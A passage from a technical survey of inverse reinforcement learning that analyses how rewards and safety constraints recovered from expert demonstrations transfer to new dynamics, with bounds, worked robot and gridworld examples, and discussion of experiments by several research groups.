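With more than two experts, the theorem still applies to the pair with the largest θ₂, but it does not use information from the other experts. If three experts together determine the reward but no two of them do, θ₂ is zero for every pair and the theorem gives no bound.

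### One expert and nearby dynamics

With one expert and an unrestricted reward, exact transfer to nearby dynamics is out of reach, but Theorem 3.11 shows that the loss is small if the dynamics change little. Let D be the largest distance between two rewards in the class, and θ_max the largest principal angle between the old and the new dynamics. A reward with misfit ε̂ under P₀ then loses at most

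ε_P = (2/η) · max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max)

under P. The first step is the same as for two experts and puts r̂ within √(2ε̂/σ) of the truth modulo the old shaping. Switching to the new shaping subspace can add at most D sin θ_max, because sin θ_max is the largest difference between the projections of a unit vector onto the two subspaces. The upper half of Lemma 3.6 then gives the loss. The first term shrinks as the observer collects demonstrations, and the second does not.

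The theorems use different angles because they bound different errors. Two experts must differ in every direction except the constants, so the smallest non-trivial angle limits how much can be learned from them. Transfer from one expert requires all directions to stay roughly in place, so the error bound depends on the largest angle.

The delivery robot illustrates the square law. Without a cap, a reward of 2 per shortcut and a reward of 2.22 per step in the bay explain the robot's behavior on the dry floor equally well, so ε̂ = 0. The robot starts in the aisle or the bay with equal probability, which satisfies the coverage condition. The table gives the loss from optimizing the bay reward when the shortcut reward is the true one and the floor sometimes holds the robot in the bay for another step. The bound uses D = 3.73, the distance between the two rewards, and the paper's explicit value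 of η.

| Chance of getting stuck | θ_max | Actual loss | Bound from Theorem 3.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13° | 0.0000054 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 8.8° | 0.015 | 1,300 |

Between the rows, the actual loss rises by a factor of about 2,700 and sin²θ_max by about 4,400, so the angle predicts how the loss grows but not its size. The whole regularized value is only around 1.5 here, so the bound is somewhat informative at 1% and uninformative at 50%.

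Small changes in the transition matrix always give small angles, because Proposition 3.9 bounds sin θ_max by γ/(1 − γ) · √(n/k) times the spectral norm of P − P₀. The converse is false because in Example 3.3 with β = 0, P₀ and P₁ assign very different probabilities to every transition but have the same shaping subspace. Any reward that explains an expert in one therefore transfers perfectly to the other.

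Hao and colleagues also study transfer from one source environment to one target, and they prove regret bounds that don't depend on an angle. They can do this because they fix the average reward of some reference policy in every state, which removes the shaping ambiguity. If the assumed averages are wrong, the learner can incur the loss that the D² sin²θ_max term accounts for, which their regret bounds don't include.

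### The size of the constants

Corollary 3.13 inserts explicit values of η and σ into Theorem 3.10. With H = 1/(1 − γ) and a bound R on the size of any single reward, the factor that turns the misfit into the transfer loss under ordinary (Shannon) entropy is

2H² D n k^(2+H) exp(2RH/τ) / (ν_min² τ sin²(θ₂/2)).

With 2 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1, rewards between −1 and 1 on the four state-action pairs give D = 4. The numerator is then 2 × 100 × 4 × 2 × 4,096 × e²⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁵. A uniform initial state distribution guarantees only that ν_min ≥ 0.05, so even at the best possible angle, 90°, the factor multiplying the misfit is about 2.5 × 10¹⁸. To guarantee a transfer loss of at most 0.1, the observer would need a misfit of at most 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

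The corollary also covers the Tsallis entropy with parameter 1/2, which replaces −Σ p log p with 2(Σ √p − 1). Unlike the sparse Tsallis entropy, it is steep. Its factor has the same denominator, and the numerator is

4√2 H⁵ D n k² (2R/τ + 3√k)³.

For the same problem this is about 4.4 × 10⁹. The table gives both numerators, divided by τ, for other discounts and temperatures.

| γ | τ | Shannon entropy | Tsallis entropy |
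|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.6 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁶ |
| 0.9 | 2 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁹ |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.99 | 1 | 5.9 × 10¹²² | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ |

The Shannon factor grows exponentially in RH/τ, so it becomes very large when the expert is patient and the temperature is low. The Tsallis factor grows only polynomially. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that transferable rewards are easier to recover under Tsallis regularization. At γ = 0.5, however, the Shannon factor is smaller. The observer also cannot choose the regularizer, because it describes how the expert behaves.

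The difference between the two comes from rare actions. An observer learns about an action's reward from how often the expert takes it, so σ depends on the lowest probability any action can have. This probability falls exponentially with the gap in value under Shannon entropy, and as the inverse square of the gap under Tsallis entropy. In the problem above, the proof allows for a Shannon expert who takes some action as rarely as once in 10¹² choices, and a Tsallis expert who takes it as rarely as once in about 3,900.

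Even the first of these figures is pessimistic. Suppose the expert can stay in a state with reward 1 per step or move permanently to a state with reward −1 per step, and the move itself also has reward −1. With two states and rewards between −1 and 1, the expert can hardly have a stronger reason to avoid an action. The Shannon expert would still make the move about once in a million choices, which is a million times the frequency assumed in the proof.

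### How tight the bounds are

The theorems give sufficient conditions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether these conditions are tight. Their example gives part of the answer. The paper bounds the misfit of the reversed reward under P₁ by a multiple of β, but direct calculation shows that the misfit shrinks like β². The quantity sin²(θ₂/2) also shrinks like β², while the loss in the third environment stays at 0.48.

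| β | θ₂ | Misfit under P₁ | Loss in the third environment ÷ misfit | 1/sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37° | 0.000011 | 43,000 | 98,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.8° | 0.0013 | 380 | 900 |
| 0.75 | 36° | 0.18 | 2.7 | 11 |

As the angle θ₂ shrinks, the loss per unit of misfit grows like 1/sin²(θ₂/2). A bound with a weaker dependence on θ₂ would fail on this example, so the dependence in Theorem 3.10 cannot be improved.

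For β = 0.1, the bound in Corollary 3.13 is about 10²¹ times the misfit. The true multiple cannot exceed about 1,300 under any dynamics, because the regularized value in this problem always lies between 0 and 1.69.

Most of this slack comes from Lemma 3.6. The triangle step is tight in general, since an error along the bisector reaches the far corner of the diamond. Applying the lemma in the reverse direction to such an error gives a lower bound on the worst case. If the error makes an angle φ with the shaping subspace of the new dynamics, the loss is at least ησ sin²φ / sin²(θ₂/2) times the misfit. The upper bound has 1/(ησ) in place of ησ sin²φ, and the two bounds are far apart because ησ is very small. By the same reasoning, if the class for a single expert allows a large enough error in the direction of θ_max, the loss is at least (σ/2) sin²θ_max times the squared length of that error.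 The dependence on the angle is therefore correct in that case too.

A tight theorem would therefore have to replace η and σ with quantities that reflect the specific problem, and give an example of a reward whose loss reaches the bound. The curvature of F at the true reward is the natural candidate. For the robot on the floor with 50% stickiness, the loss per unit of squared distance is 0.05, while the bound with the explicit η allows 1,000.

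Two later papers use this curvature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a lower bound on the error in the recovered reward, measured by curvature, that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct. This lower bound concerns estimation in one environment, so it does not determine the worst-case loss after transfer to another. Villin and colleagues bound the transfer loss for rewards that are linear in known features. Their bound includes a bias from reward directions that cannot be identified from any training environment. With one training environment, this bias is at most a constant times the curvature under the new dynamics times sin²θ_max, where θ_max is the angle in Theorem 3.11. The factor 1/η from that theorem, with its worst-case dependence on ν_min, does not appear.

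### Wind from two directions

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of the angle θ₂ on a windy gridworld with 36 cells and four directions. With probability 1 − β, the agent reaches the cell it aims for, and with probability β the wind pushes it one cell further. One expert acts under a north wind and the other under an east wind of the same strength. When β is small, both environments are nearly the same calm grid, so θ₂ is small. It grows as β increases.

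They drew ten true rewards at random, each with values of +1 or −1 on ten state-action pairs and zero elsewhere, and computed the experts' policies under Shannon entropy with τ = 0.3. For wind strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, they generated 1,000 to 1,000,000 trajectories of 100 steps from each expert. The learner started from a random reward and ran 30,000 gradient steps to reduce the two experts' combined misfit.

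They then optimized the recovered rewards in two new environments. One has a south wind of strength 1. The other has no wind, but each action moves the agent in a different direction than before. For example, "right" moves it down and "up" moves it right.

The plots show the median over the ten runs and the range between the 20% and 80% quantiles. At larger angles, the recovered reward is closer to the true one up to a constant, and the loss is smaller in both new environments. More demonstrations also bring the recovered reward closer to the true one. The angle matters more in the grid with shifted actions than under the south wind. This is probably because a reward error that has little effect in a nearly calm grid remains fairly harmless when only the wind changes, but not when the actions are shifted.

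At small angles, the outcome depended heavily on the true reward and on the learner's random starting point, as the triangle picture predicts. The demonstrations hardly constrain the reward along the length of the diamond, so gradient descent leaves that part of the reward close to its starting value.

The experiment supports the direction of the effect in Theorem 3.10 but does not test its size. Four wind strengths are enough to rank the environments but not to confirm the 1/sin²(θ₂/2) law, and changing the wind changes the experts' behaviour as well as the angle. The learner could choose rewards whose absolute values sum to as much as 1,000. With R = 1,000 and τ = 0.3, the exponential in Corollary 3.13 is at least e⁶⁶⁶⁶ for any discount, yet the learner still recovered useful rewards at large angles.

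Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute the method's need for many demonstrations to overfitting, because it tries to match the experts' recorded visits to all 144 state-action pairs, including the noise in them. They suggest a smaller reward class as a remedy.

Villin and colleagues used principal angles to build sets of ten training dynamics. When all ten dynamics shared a shaping subspace, a reward learned from one of them did about as well as rewards learned from all ten. As the angles grew, the methods that learned from one environment increasingly stopped improving with more demonstrations. In sets that mixed small and large angles, a reward learned from one environment lost up to 0.24 on unseen dynamics, compared with 0.13 for the best method that chose among the ten.

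## How a recovered reward-constraint pair performs under new dynamics

A learner that uses a recovered reward and constraint in a new environment can lose reward, violate the expert's limit, or both. Lost reward and violations need separate bounds, because a learner that violates the limit often gets more reward than the expert.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) bound the loss for experts without constraints. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the transfer of a learned cost when the new reward is known. Neither paper bounds the two failures of a jointly learned reward-constraint pair. The bounds for such pairs below follow from the definitions by short convexity arguments and are not published theorems.

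### Two bounds for a learned pair

The expert has reward r, cost c and threshold b, and the dynamics change to P. The learner plans with r̂, ĉ and b̂ instead and ends up with the occupancy measure μ̂. The expert's own optimum under P is μ\*. Write J(μ) = rᵀμ − f(μ) for the regularized value under the true reward, and

δ = max |c − ĉ| + |b − b̂|

for the error in the constraint, where the maximum runs over state-action pairs. The violation is then at most δ:

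cᵀμ̂ − b = (c − ĉ)ᵀμ̂ + (ĉᵀμ̂ − b̂) + (b̂ − b) ≤ δ.

The first term is at most the largest cost error because the entries of μ̂ add up to one. The middle term is at most zero because the learner stays within its own limit. The reward error does not appear in the bound, so even a learner with a badly wrong reward exceeds the limit by at most δ.

The lost reward is harder to bound because the expert's policy may exceed the learner's limit. Suppose that under P some policy with occupancy μₛ keeps its true cost at least m below b. Mix a share δ/m of μₛ into μ\*. The true cost of the mixture is at most b − δ, so its learned cost is at most b̂ and the learner may use it. Since J is concave, the mixture is worth at most (δ/m)(J(μ\*) − J(μₛ)) less than μ\*. The learner then loses a little more by choosing among the permitted policies with r̂ instead of r. Altogether,

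J(μ\*) − J(μ̂) ≤ dist(r, r̂)²/(2η) + (δ/m)(J(μ\*) − J(μₛ)),

where dist is the distance modulo shaping under P. The first term is the upper half of the reward-distance lemma. It survives the constraint because strong convexity limits how far a reward error can move the optimum inside any convex set.

The assumptions are:

- the expert's reward, cost and threshold stay the same, and the learner knows P and solves its own problem exactly;
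- some policy stays at least m below the true cap under P, with m ≥ δ, which also guarantees that the learner's problem has a solution;
- the regularizer is strongly convex in the occupancy measure with constant η, which for entropy requires every policy to visit every state.

Without the last assumption, the first term becomes the difference between the largest and smallest entries of r − r̂. With several caps, δ is the largest constraint error and m is the smallest margin.

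The ratio (J(μ\*) − J(μₛ))/m is the upper limit on the multiplier that Ying and colleagues derived from Slater's condition, so the second term is the constraint error times this limit. Suppose the observer of the delivery robot learns everything correctly except the cap, which the observer estimates as 0.18 instead of 0.2. The table compares the dry floor, the floor that holds the robot in the bay half the time, and a new building where one detour in five slips into the bay. The bound takes μₛ from a robot that never takes the shortcut.

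| New building | Margin m | Multiplier at the true cap | Lost reward | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.20 | 3.65 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Sticky floor | 0.20 | 2.80 | 0.057 | 0.073 |
| Slipping detour | 0.047 | 7.52 | 0.160 | 0.187 |

In the last building, even a robot that never takes the shortcut spends 15% of its time in the bay, so if the observer had learned a cap below 0.15, the learner's problem would have had no solution. The same small error in the cap causes more than twice as much loss in this building as on the dry floor.

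### A cost that was right only in the old building

The bounds depend on the error in the learned cost, which the observer cannot measure. Even with perfect demonstrations and a known reward, the learned cost may differ from the true one by shaping under the old dynamics P₀. This difference is harmless under P₀ but not when the dynamics change.

Suppose c − ĉ = (E − γP₀)w for some function w of the state, and the learned threshold matches, so that b − b̂ = (1 − γ)ν₀ᵀw. The two constraints allow the same policies under P₀. Under P, with the same starting distribution, the flow equation turns the violation into

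cᵀμ̂ − b ≤ γ μ̂ᵀ(P − P₀)w,

with equality when the learner's limit binds. The violation is the discount times the average change in the expected w at the next state.

For example, the robot's learner may cap shortcuts instead of time in the bay, which corresponds to w = 1 in the bay and 0 in the aisle. The sticky floor raises the chance of staying in the bay from 0 to 0.5, and the learner spends 36% of its time there. The formula gives a violation of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.364 = 0.164, which is exactly the excess over the 20% limit. With a 1% chance of getting stuck, the excess is 0.0018. The violation shrinks in proportion to the change in the dynamics, while the loss from a shaped reward shrinks with the square of the change, so small changes affect the limit more than the reward.

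The 2024 paper by Yue and colleagues contains related lemmas for experts without an entropy bonus. One shows that, for a fixed policy, replacing c by ĉ changes the expected total cost by at most max |c − ĉ|/(1 − γ). This is the cost-error part of δ on the occupancy scale, and the argument works under any dynamics. Another lemma bounds the cost error that comes from estimating the environment. One term of the bound is γ|(P − P̂)Vᶜ|, where P̂ is the estimate of P and Vᶜ is the expected total cost from each state. This term has the same form as the violation formula above. The other term accounts for the error in the reward advantages. These lemmas compare an environment with an estimate of it, so applying them to a different environment takes the extra step above.

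### The wrong price in a new building

The observer could drop the constraint and reuse the effective reward r − ξc, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) warn that this reward may not generalize. Under the new dynamics P, the correct effective reward is r − ξ′c, where ξ′ is the multiplier for the new problem, so the old one is off by (ξ′ − ξ)c.

The sign decides which failure occurs. The learner's μ̂ is best for r − ξc and the expert's μ\* is best for r − ξ′c. Writing down both optimality inequalities and adding them gives

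(ξ′ − ξ)(cᵀμ̂ − cᵀμ\*) ≥ 0.

If the new Lagrange multiplier is higher than the old one, the learner's cost is at least the expert's, and it exceeds the cap unless c is pure shaping under P. If the new multiplier is lower, the learner stays further below the cap than it needs to. In the extreme case, the cap no longer binds, so the correct multiplier is zero, but the learner still uses the old one.

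| Reward learned on → used on | Old price ξ | Right price ξ′ | Time in the bay (cap 20%) | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky floor → dry floor | 2.80 | 3.65 | 27% | −0.22 |
| Dry floor → slipping detour | 3.65 | 7.52 | 34% | −0.75 |
| Dry floor → sticky floor | 3.65 | 2.80 | 8% | 0.39 |

On the sticky floor, each shortcut leads to more time in the bay, so a lower penalty per step is enough to deter the robot. Where detours slip, both the shortcut and the detour can end in the bay, so deterring the robot from the shortcut takes a much higher penalty. The losses in the first two rows are negative because the robot gains value by breaking the limit. In the last row, it obeys the limit but loses more than half of the expert's value of 0.73.

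The reward-distance lemma applies to the error (ξ′ − ξ)c, but it bounds a particular quantity, the loss in the priced objective (r − ξ′c)ᵀμ − f(μ). When the cap binds, this priced gap satisfies

priced gap = lost reward + ξ′ · (cᵀμ̂ − b) ≤ (ξ′ − ξ)² dist(c, 0)²/(2η).

The two failures can nearly cancel in this sum. In the first row of the table, the priced gap is only 0.03, although the robot exceeds its cap by seven percentage points. In the last row, the gap is 0.05, although the lost reward is 0.39. A small priced gap alone therefore guarantees neither safety nor good performance. Separately, strong convexity limits the difference between the learner's cost and the expert's to at most |ξ′ − ξ| dist(c, 0)²/η.

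With the explicit constants, these bounds are very loose. Suppose the robot starts in the aisle or the bay with equal probability, which meets the coverage condition. The price is then 4.17 on the dry floor and 3.29 on the sticky one, and dist(c, 0)² on the sticky floor is 0.29. For a reward moved from the dry floor to the sticky one, the lemma bounds the priced gap by 219, while the actual gap is 0.03.

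If the observer knows the cap, a simple repair is to keep the old effective reward and impose the cap as a constraint. If ξ′ ≥ ξ, the constraint adds the missing multiplier ξ′ − ξ and the learner behaves exactly as the expert does, so the first two rows of the table become perfect transfers. If ξ′ < ξ, the cap has no effect and the learner remains too cautious.

The same reasoning applies to any other reward r + αc that explains the expert under a known cap. If the true cap still applies and binds under P, such a reward reproduces the expert's behaviour whenever ξ′ + α ≥ 0. A positive α therefore leads to the wrong behaviour only where the cap is slack.

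### One penalty for two experts

A constraint penalty that is right for one task can be wrong for another, just as it can be wrong under new dynamics. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in Proposition 2 of *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that there may be no single penalty that explains the behavior of two experts who obey the same constraints, even if the observer knows their rewards.

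Their counterexample has one state and two actions, each with its probability capped at one half, so the only feasible policy is an even split. The first expert earns 1 from either action, and the second earns 0 from one and 1 from the other. For an even split to be optimal without the caps, the two actions must have equal reward after the penalty. The first expert therefore needs the same penalty on both actions, while the second needs penalties that differ by 1, so no single penalty function works for both.

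The experts in the proof have no entropy bonus, but the conclusion also holds with one, because a soft-optimal agent splits evenly only between equal rewards. Their Proposition 1, however, depends on the absence of entropy. It states that an inferred reward can have unsafe optimal policies even in the original environment, since an unregularized MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy and the caps here require a random one. With entropy, the expert's policy is the only optimal policy for the effective reward.

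The problem also remains under strict slack. When τ = 1 and the probability of the second action is capped at 3/4, an expert with a reward gap of 2 has a multiplier of 0.90. With the same penalty, an agent with a gap of 3 takes the second action 89% of the time, which exceeds the cap. An agent with a gap of 1.5 takes it 64.5% of the time, although the cap allows 75%.

### Learning a cost or correcting the reward

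Yue and colleagues (2025) compare the two strategies. An ICRL solver infers a cost, then solves a constrained problem in the new environment. An inverse reward correction (IRC) solver infers a term Δr that makes the expert optimal for r + Δr without a constraint, then adds the same Δr to the new reward. In the notation above, Δr corresponds to −ξc. Most of their analysis concerns experts without an entropy bonus, and only their theorem on optimality after transfer uses entropy regularization.

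For training, they assume a simulator that returns a next state and an expert action for any state-action pair. They measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets of solutions, which is the furthest that a member of one set can lie from the other set. Up to logarithms, the numbers of samples that suffice for accuracy ε are

IRC: 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

ICRL: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²),

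for S states, A actions and rewards up to R. They describe the difference as a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9. The constant σ matters more. It grows with the largest cost and with R divided by the smallest nonzero reward advantage. If rewards and costs go up to 1 and that advantage is 0.1, σ adds another factor of about a thousand. Both counts are upper bounds on what suffices, so they do not prove that learning a cost needs more data, although the correction also converged faster in the experiments.

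A reward correction that enforces a constraint in the source environment can stop doing so after transfer. In one worked example, a grid is two cells wide and five long, the discount is 0.7, the goal is worth 10, and a forbidden cell lies on the direct route. With a correction of −3 on that cell, the direct route is worth 1.9 at the point of decision and the detour 2.4, so the agent avoids the cell. In the target environment, the goal is worth 20 and four cells have 30% randomness. The direct route is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.05, so the agent enters the forbidden cell, which a learned hard constraint would still exclude.

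The example depends on the choice of −3. A correction of −10 also explains the expert's behavior, and it would have made the direct route worth −0.2 in the target. If an expert never enters a cell, its behavior doesn't determine the size of that cell's penalty, so a cautious observer can pick a large one. If the expert is entropy-regularized and the cap is soft, the observer has no such choice, because the frequency of each action determines the correction up to shaping.

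Their safety guarantee for learned costs, Lemma 5.2, assumes a hard constraint. It states that any feasible cost keeps the learner away from state-action pairs that would earn more than the expert's choice in both environments. The expert must have avoided these pairs because of the constraint, so any feasible cost is positive there, and the hard constraint's threshold of zero forbids any positive cost. The lemma does not cover a forbidden pair that was unattractive in the source. The expert had no reason to choose it anyway, so the demonstrations do not reveal that it is forbidden, and a new reward may make it attractive.

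Under a soft cap, Yue and colleagues (2025) show that a learned cost can fail too. In the same grid, let the true cost of the cell be 1 and the threshold be 0.8, leaving out the common discount factor. A learned cost of 0.85 rules out the direct route, as the true cost does. In the target, a step towards the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The route's learned cost falls to 0.765, so the learner accepts the route, but its true cost is 0.9, which still exceeds the threshold. The cost error of 0.15 is the δ in the violation bound. An entropy-regularized expert with a binding cap would have revealed the cost's scale, because the expert's expected cost must equal the threshold.

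Both solvers were tested in four 7 × 7 gridworlds with a discount of 0.7. Agents took a random action 5% of the time in the source environments and 10% in the targets. The goal reward rose from 1 in the source environments to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four targets. In the targets, policies based on the corrections incurred costs above zero, while with the learned costs, violations converged to zero and rewards converged to the expert's. The curves are averages over three random seeds.

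A separate test with a soft threshold of 0.015 changed only the goal reward:

| Goal reward in the target | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Learned cost | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

A fixed penalty would produce this pattern, since a larger reward needs a larger penalty to offset it. The pattern is weaker evidence about new dynamics. The gridworld targets change the reward by up to a factor of 15 but the randomness of the transitions by only five percentage points, so the reward probably causes most of the failures. If the expert had no entropy regularization and the dynamics were unchanged, multiplying the penalty by the same factor as the reward would restore the original behaviour.

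They also used a simulated two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, which must not run back past a certain point. The target environment scaled rewards by 1.1 and added noise with standard deviation 0.1 to observations. Again, the correction reached zero violations sooner than the learned cost in the source environment but failed to prevent them in the target environment, where the learned cost did better.

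### A transfer theorem for learned costs

For optimality, Yue and colleagues (2025) add an entropy bonus and adapt the definition of ε-transferability. A learned cost ĉ is ε-transferable to a reward r′ and dynamics P′ if the true constrained expert there is within ε of optimal for the penalized objective (r′ − ξ′ĉ)ᵀμ − f(μ). This definition evaluates the expert under the learned cost, whereas that of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) evaluates the learner under the true reward.

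Their Theorem 5.7 assumes that the source and target share the true cost and that every policy spends a minimum share of time in each feasible state. It also assumes that the gap is at most ε₁ when the new reward and price meet the old dynamics. The conclusion is that ĉ is ε-transferable with

ε = (2/η) max(d₁² sin²θ_max / 2, 2ε₁/σ_R),

where σ_R is the lower curvature constant of the reward-distance lemma, θ_max the largest principal angle between the two dynamics, and d₁ the distance between c and ĉ modulo shaping under P′.

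The printed formula needs correcting. The two priced rewards differ by ξ′(c − ĉ), so the multiplier belongs in the first term, and the last step of the proof does not justify the division by 2. More seriously, d₁ must be the full distance between the costs. Suppose ĉ is wrong only by shaping under the old dynamics, which makes ε₁ zero. By the lower half of the reward-distance lemma, the gap is at least (σ_R/2)ξ′²d₁². The printed bound is d₁² sin²θ_max/η, which falls below that once the angle is small enough. With these changes the result reads

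ε = (2/η) max(ξ′² ‖c − ĉ‖² sin²θ_max, 2ε₁/σ_R),

which is the single-expert theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) applied to r′ − ξ′c and r′ − ξ′ĉ.

The corrected theorem bounds only the gap in the Lagrangian, which can be small even when the policy clearly violates the constraint: the robot that exceeds its cap by seven points has a gap of 0.03. The theorem also fixes the multiplier at ξ′, its value for the true cost. A learner who solves the constrained problem with the recovered cost ĉ finds a different multiplier, so the theorem does not describe that learner's policy. The paper presents the result for hard constraints, but no finite multiplier enforces a threshold of zero on an entropy-regularized agent. The theorem therefore applies to soft constraints, for which the paper's safety guarantee does not hold.

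### Transfer experiments with learned constraints

Lindner and colleagues learn a set of safe behaviours, rather than a penalty, from safe demonstrations with different, unknown rewards. They describe each demonstration by its expected discounted feature totals and assume that every cost is a weighted sum of the features. Any policy whose totals lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated totals is then also safe, and their algorithm, CoCoRL, lets the learner choose any such policy.

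This argument extends to new dynamics, because the limits apply to the totals however the agent produces them. The limits are conservative, though, and how conservative depends on the features. Suppose the observer has seen one robot that never takes the shortcut and one that uses the full cap on the dry floor. If the only feature is time in the bay, the learner on the sticky floor may use anything up to 20%. If the features are the four entries of the occupancy measure, every average of the demonstrations has 0.9 steps in the bay per shortcut. On the sticky floor the ratio is 1.64, so the learner is not allowed to take the shortcut at all.

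Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three IRL methods. One averaged the inferred rewards, one learned a shared penalty, and one learned a shared penalty given the true rewards. The tests used 10 × 10 gridworlds with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited amount, over 100 random seeds. CoCoRL stayed safe in the original setting, with new goals, and when the agent moved from a grid with 20% random actions to a deterministic one. None of the IRL methods learned safe policies, not even the one given the true rewards. An idealized imitator, which chose the best demonstrated policy for each new reward, was safe in the original setting and with new goals, but not when the dynamics changed.

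In one driving-simulator test, the learner saw only left and right turns at an intersection and then had to go straight. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. CoCoRL again stayed safe and reached high returns with about 200 demonstrations, although it sometimes stood still when its optimizer found no permitted policy. The IRL methods mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances, and they violated the constraints much more often when the reward changed. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the penalty probably no longer had the right magnitude, which is the same problem as a multiplier with the wrong value.

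Jang and colleagues solve for a new multiplier whenever they move their learned cost to a new environment. They trained on 32 demonstrations of a tray carrying a bar-shaped object and tested in 6,000 simulated environments with three kinds of object. A new object changes the dynamics because it tips and slides differently. Half of the environments used start and goal positions close to the demonstrations, and half used random ones. Their method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, a success rate up to 72% higher than the next best method's. Three of the five competing methods performed similarly when the positions were close to the demonstrations, but their success rates dropped sharply with new objects. The other two consistently had the lowest success rates.

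The method also had the lowest violation rate in following a wall and wiping a surface, each tested on 100 random curves. After learning from 16 demonstrations with a bar, a real robot arm carried a T-shaped object without large tilts.

The competing methods also passed their learned constraints to a constrained planner, so re-solving the multiplier cannot explain the advantage. Jang and colleagues attribute it to the split between task and constraint. In a separate reaching task, their inferred cost was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while the other methods' costs still contained much of it. The task reward left in those costs is a cost error in the sense of δ, and it becomes harmful when the object changes because the task-specific part of the cost then forbids the wrong things. No transfer theorem accompanies the experiments, and the success rates do not distinguish constraint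 violations from failures to reach the goal.

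## How many demonstrations are needed and which dynamics to choose

Jang and colleagues learned a usable constraint from 16 or 32 demonstrations, but their experiments don't establish a general rule for how many to collect. The transfer bounds don't either, because they start from a given misfit, which is the most that an observed expert loses under the recovered reward. Sample-size theorems give a number of recorded trajectories sufficient to make the misfit small.

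### A sample-size bound for capped experts

Theorem 5.1 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) covers an expert who obeys known caps. The observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one. R is the largest absolute value of any feature. The observer estimates the expert's occupancy measure from discounted visit counts in N trajectories of T steps, and solves the min-max problem of constrained IRL with this estimate in place of the true measure. With

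N = ⌈(32R²/ε²) log(2d/δ)⌉ and T = ⌈log(ε/(8R)) / log γ⌉,

the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward under the same caps loses at most ε under the true reward, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For R = 1, ε = 0.1, 20 features, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the factor 32R²/ε² is 3,200 and log(800) is 6.68, so the observer needs N = 21,391 trajectories of 42 steps each, or about 900,000 recorded actions. Halving ε quadruples N, while doubling the number of features adds only about 2,200 trajectories. Raising γ to 0.99 lengthens each trajectory to 437 steps but does not change N.

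These constants come from sampling error and truncation error. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, puts each feature's estimated total within ε/4 of its expectation. Stopping after T steps changes each total by at most ε/8. Because the weights are bounded, the error in the expert's estimated return is at most 3ε/8 for every reward in the class. The recovered policy minimizes the regularizer plus the worst mismatch in return over the class, and the expert's policy is one of the candidates, so this error enters the bound at most twice. The caps only restrict the candidates, so N doesn't depend on the thresholds or on the number of caps, states or actions.

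For an entropy-regularized expert, the theorem also limits how much the two policies differ. The absolute differences in action probabilities, summed over actions and averaged over the states the expert visits, are at most √(2ε/τ). This bound is 0.45 for ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, so the learner could still choose differently in up to 22% of cases.

The theorem bounds the loss in the training environment under the training caps, but not the loss after transfer. In the one-state example, where the true reward gap is 2 and the expert takes the second action at its cap of 3/4, suppose the observer allows gaps up to 5 and records 100 choices. If 77 of them are the second action, the sampled share exceeds the cap, so every increase in the gap improves the fit and the min-max problem returns 5. If 73 are the second action, it returns log(73/27) ≈ 0.99. Under the cap, a gap of 5 gives no loss and a gap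 of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.02. Without the cap, the losses are 0.10 and 0.08. With more data, the lower estimate moves towards 1.10 but the upper one stays at 5, so the observer's estimate never converges to 2.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also tested sampled demonstrations in their gridworld. They drew between 10 and 10,000 trajectories of 10,000 steps, repeated each setting ten times, and searched over rewards on all 36 cells. For 10,000 trajectories, the formula guarantees a loss of at most 0.15 at δ = 0.05. For 10 trajectories the bound is 4.8, more than the largest possible regularized value of 1.9. The error in the recovered policy shrank towards zero with more data when the learning algorithm included the caps, but remained large when it left them out, probably because no reward in the bounded class could reproduce the penalty on the hazard zones.

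Limiting the sum of the absolute reward weights gave recovered rewards much closer to the truth than limiting the sum of their squares, whether or not the learner knew the caps. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to the first limit's tendency to produce rewards with few nonzero entries. The true reward has only two, each 0.5, and it meets both limits exactly, so the observer's prior knowledge was unusually good.

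### Several experts and an end-to-end guarantee

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) analyse K unconstrained experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics. Their Algorithm 1 searches for the reward that makes the sum of the experts' losses as small as possible, among rewards whose absolute values sum to at most one. It starts from any such reward and repeats these steps:

1. For each environment, run a reinforcement learning method that finds a nearly optimal policy for the current reward.
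2. Simulate trajectories from each policy and estimate its occupancy measure.
3. Lower the reward of the state-action pairs that the policies visit more than the experts do, and raise it for those they visit less, adding up the differences over all environments.
4. If the new reward lies outside the class, replace it with the nearest reward inside.

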